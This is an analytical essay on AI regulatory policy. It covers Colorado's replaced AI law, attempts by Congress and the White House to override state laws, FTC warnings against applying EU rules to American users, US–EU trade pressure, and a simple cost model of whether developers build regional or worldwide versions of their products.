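Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It covered companies that develop or use systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. These areas resemble the EU's stand-alone high-risk uses. Both developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' effects.

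The duties in Colorado's AI law were due to apply in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. A week before Polis signed it, the European Parliament and the Council had agreed to postpone the EU's high-risk rules. The timing is probably a coincidence, since Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law.

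The change confused even some of the technology press. On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still reported that the law was about to start, more than three weeks after Colorado had replaced it.

Colorado's new law mostly requires companies to give information and let people challenge decisions. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) lists the main duties in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Developers must tell their customers a system's purpose, its limits and the categories of data they trained it on. A company using the system must notify people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and must tell them how to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company gets 60 days to fix a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

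Commentators disagree about whether Colorado's change is a retreat. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) describes a repeal followed by a replacement law, while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. For a company that prepared early, this distinction matters less than how much of its work it can still use. A developer can mostly reuse the documentation it wrote for the old law, but a bank's spending on a risk-management programme for that law is a sunk cost unless another law or the bank's own needs justify keeping the programme.

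Companies that waited did better because they avoided the cost of the old law, which never applied, and the 60-day correction period now reduces their risk if they are late in complying with the new one. The attorney general published draft rules for the new law on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, 67 days before the law begins. It is still undecided how much an AI system must contribute to a decision before the law covers it, and the attorney general's office proposed both a low and a high threshold. A vendor whose software only sorts applications might be covered under the low threshold but not the high one.

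### How firms outside Colorado responded

Direct evidence of preparation is scarce. The most visible reaction from a developer based outside Colorado was xAI's lawsuit, and enforcement has been suspended since (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked the attorney general to reconsider the draft rules, partly because of the short time left to comply (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The request suggests that many members were not ready, though trade groups ask for more time even when their members are ready.

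Colorado is a weak test of Bradford's mechanism because it has about six million people, less than 2% of the US population, and a firm would lose little by leaving it out. Some employers did this in 2021, when they advertised remote jobs that Coloradans could not apply for, to avoid a state law on publishing salaries.

California's rules on automated decisions make leaving Colorado less attractive. They take effect on the same day as Colorado's, though Zweifel-Keegan (2026) stresses in *A view from DC* that the two states' thresholds are very different. A national employer that must write notices for Californians can adapt them for Coloradans at little extra cost.

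There is no public sign that a developer outside the United States changed a product for Colorado or stopped doing so. A German company that sells hiring software in Munich and Denver, for example, would need technical documents for the EU that cover much of what Colorado requires of developers, so the two laws together would ordinarily give it a stronger reason to prepare than either alone. But legislators in both places delayed and softened their rules in the same spring. The earlier calculation, in which a second law made a redesign worthwhile, was based on the assumption that the two reversals were independent. Because they came so close together, the second law added less security than it seemed to.

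### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state laws, and the Trump administration has pressed it to do so. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. The order singled out Colorado's law. The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March 2026, but by June the bill to override state laws was stuck in committee, according to Tech Times.

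States have meanwhile added requirements. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has required employers to say in mass layoff notices whether AI played a part. Illinois has passed a law that requires yearly audits by independent third parties. Developers of the largest models now face more American rules than they did just before Trump repealed the 2023 order. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold as that order, 10²⁶ operations.

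A federal override of state laws would be a far larger reversal than any single state's because it would end many rules at once. But the possibility has existed for more than a year and has not visibly slowed developers' compliance with California's law. Publishing a framework is a small burden compared with the fine and bad publicity a developer would face if it stopped complying and the override failed.

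### How much there was to undo

The evidence suggests that the 2023 order left little for its repeal to undo. The order covered at most about 15 companies, called for reports that would have taken each of them weeks, and set no limits on what they could release. The companies had separately agreed to government testing, which they continued after the repeal, and more developers now take part than in 2024. The repeal is therefore not as strong a sign as often assumed that political reversals weaken AI safety work.

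The repeal may still have done harm that does not appear as a change in companies' behaviour. In 2024 the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations was above all or virtually all models in use, so the duty would have covered more models as they grew. The repeal ended it just as it was starting to matter. Between January 2025 and January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, no American law required a developer to report to anyone on a model above that threshold. What those reports would have contained cannot be inferred from the companies' later conduct.

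Colorado provides somewhat stronger evidence that reversal weakens compliance. Its original law was binding and would have cost companies money every year. But no company ever had to comply with it, so it is weak evidence of how firms that already follow a rule respond when the rule is reversed. The closest American test of that is still the emission limits, where carmakers kept their existing cars and cut their investment in future ones.

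### When a home government opposes the global version

An American developer may have to consider how its own government will react if it applies an EU rule at home, even if that rule is certain to last. On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Signal and X. In the letters he named the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle illegal and harmful content, Britain's Online Safety Act, and a British law that can force companies to weaken encryption.

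FTC Chair Ferguson described the de facto Brussels effect as a problem, writing that foreign governments might count on companies' incentive to simplify their work by "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions" (Insurance Journal, 2025). His legal argument relies on the law against unfair and deceptive practices. According to the FTC, a company that promises its customers secure communications and then weakens them to satisfy a foreign government could be deceiving those customers. Applying policies designed for foreign laws to American users could also break the law, according to *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, written for clients of the law firm Skadden (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025).

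A warning letter is not a ruling, and a court might reject the theory, particularly where a company openly tells Americans which policy it applies. But companies had recently seen that FTC scrutiny could change their behaviour. Nine days earlier, the FTC had closed its investigation of the heavy-truck makers after they promised in writing to ignore their agreement with California.

The United States also put pressure on Britain over a single product, Apple's encrypted backups. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups, including those of people outside Britain. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users only. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, and press reports in October described a new order limited to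 British users. Apple had chosen a regional version before Washington intervened, so American pressure probably changed the British demand more than it changed Apple's plans.

### Trade threats and the EU's answer

The administration has also threatened the EU itself. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 proposed tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines on American companies. On the day of Ferguson's letters, the EU and the United States published a joint trade statement agreeing to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US trade representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral.

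The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory. It kept enforcing its laws, fining Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business and X €120 million in December under the Digital Services Act. It also did not change its position on the Digital Markets Act in 2026.

### Why this favours regional versions

A tariff threat affects a developer's choice by raising the chance that the EU will drop a rule. The FTC letters don't change that chance, but they make it more costly for the developer to apply the rule in America, much as lost commissions did for Apple's app stores.

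In the redesign example, the worldwide version cost 40 once and saved 10 a year, so it broke even at a 25% chance of repeal. Suppose applying the rule at home also brings a 5% yearly chance of an American case costing 100 in fines, lawyers and lost contracts. That costs 5 a year on average, which halves the saving, so the redesign is cheaper only if the chance of repeal is below 12.5%. At a 10% yearly chance of such a case, the average cost cancels the saving, and the redesign never recovers its initial cost, even if the EU rule is permanent.

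The two kinds of pressure can also change a developer's choice together when neither would alone. For a rule with a 10% yearly chance of repeal, the developer would still redesign if trade threats raised that chance to 15%, or if the FTC added a cost of 5 a year. If both happened, the developer would choose the regional version, because with the FTC's added cost it would redesign only if the chance of repeal were no higher than 12.5%.

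How much of this applies to AI depends on what the foreign rule requires. Ferguson's theory applies only if complying with the rule leaves American users worse off, for example with weaker encryption or fewer visible posts. Testing a model for dangerous abilities or publishing a summary of its training data harms no customer, so most of the EU's rules for general-purpose models are hard to challenge this way. The theory fits rules about what a model may say better, because a developer that trained its worldwide model to avoid manipulation as the EU defines it could be accused of censoring Americans to satisfy the EU. The administration has also ordered federal agencies not to buy "woke AI", which gives developers that want government contracts another reason to keep European expectations about discrimination out of the version they sell in the United States.

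The unpublished testing framework may create a more direct conflict. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. The EU's AI Office has the power to examine models on the European market. If the framework did forbid sharing, an American developer could not satisfy both Washington and the EU, even with a regional version of its product, because the AI Office would want to test the same model that Washington had told the company not to share.
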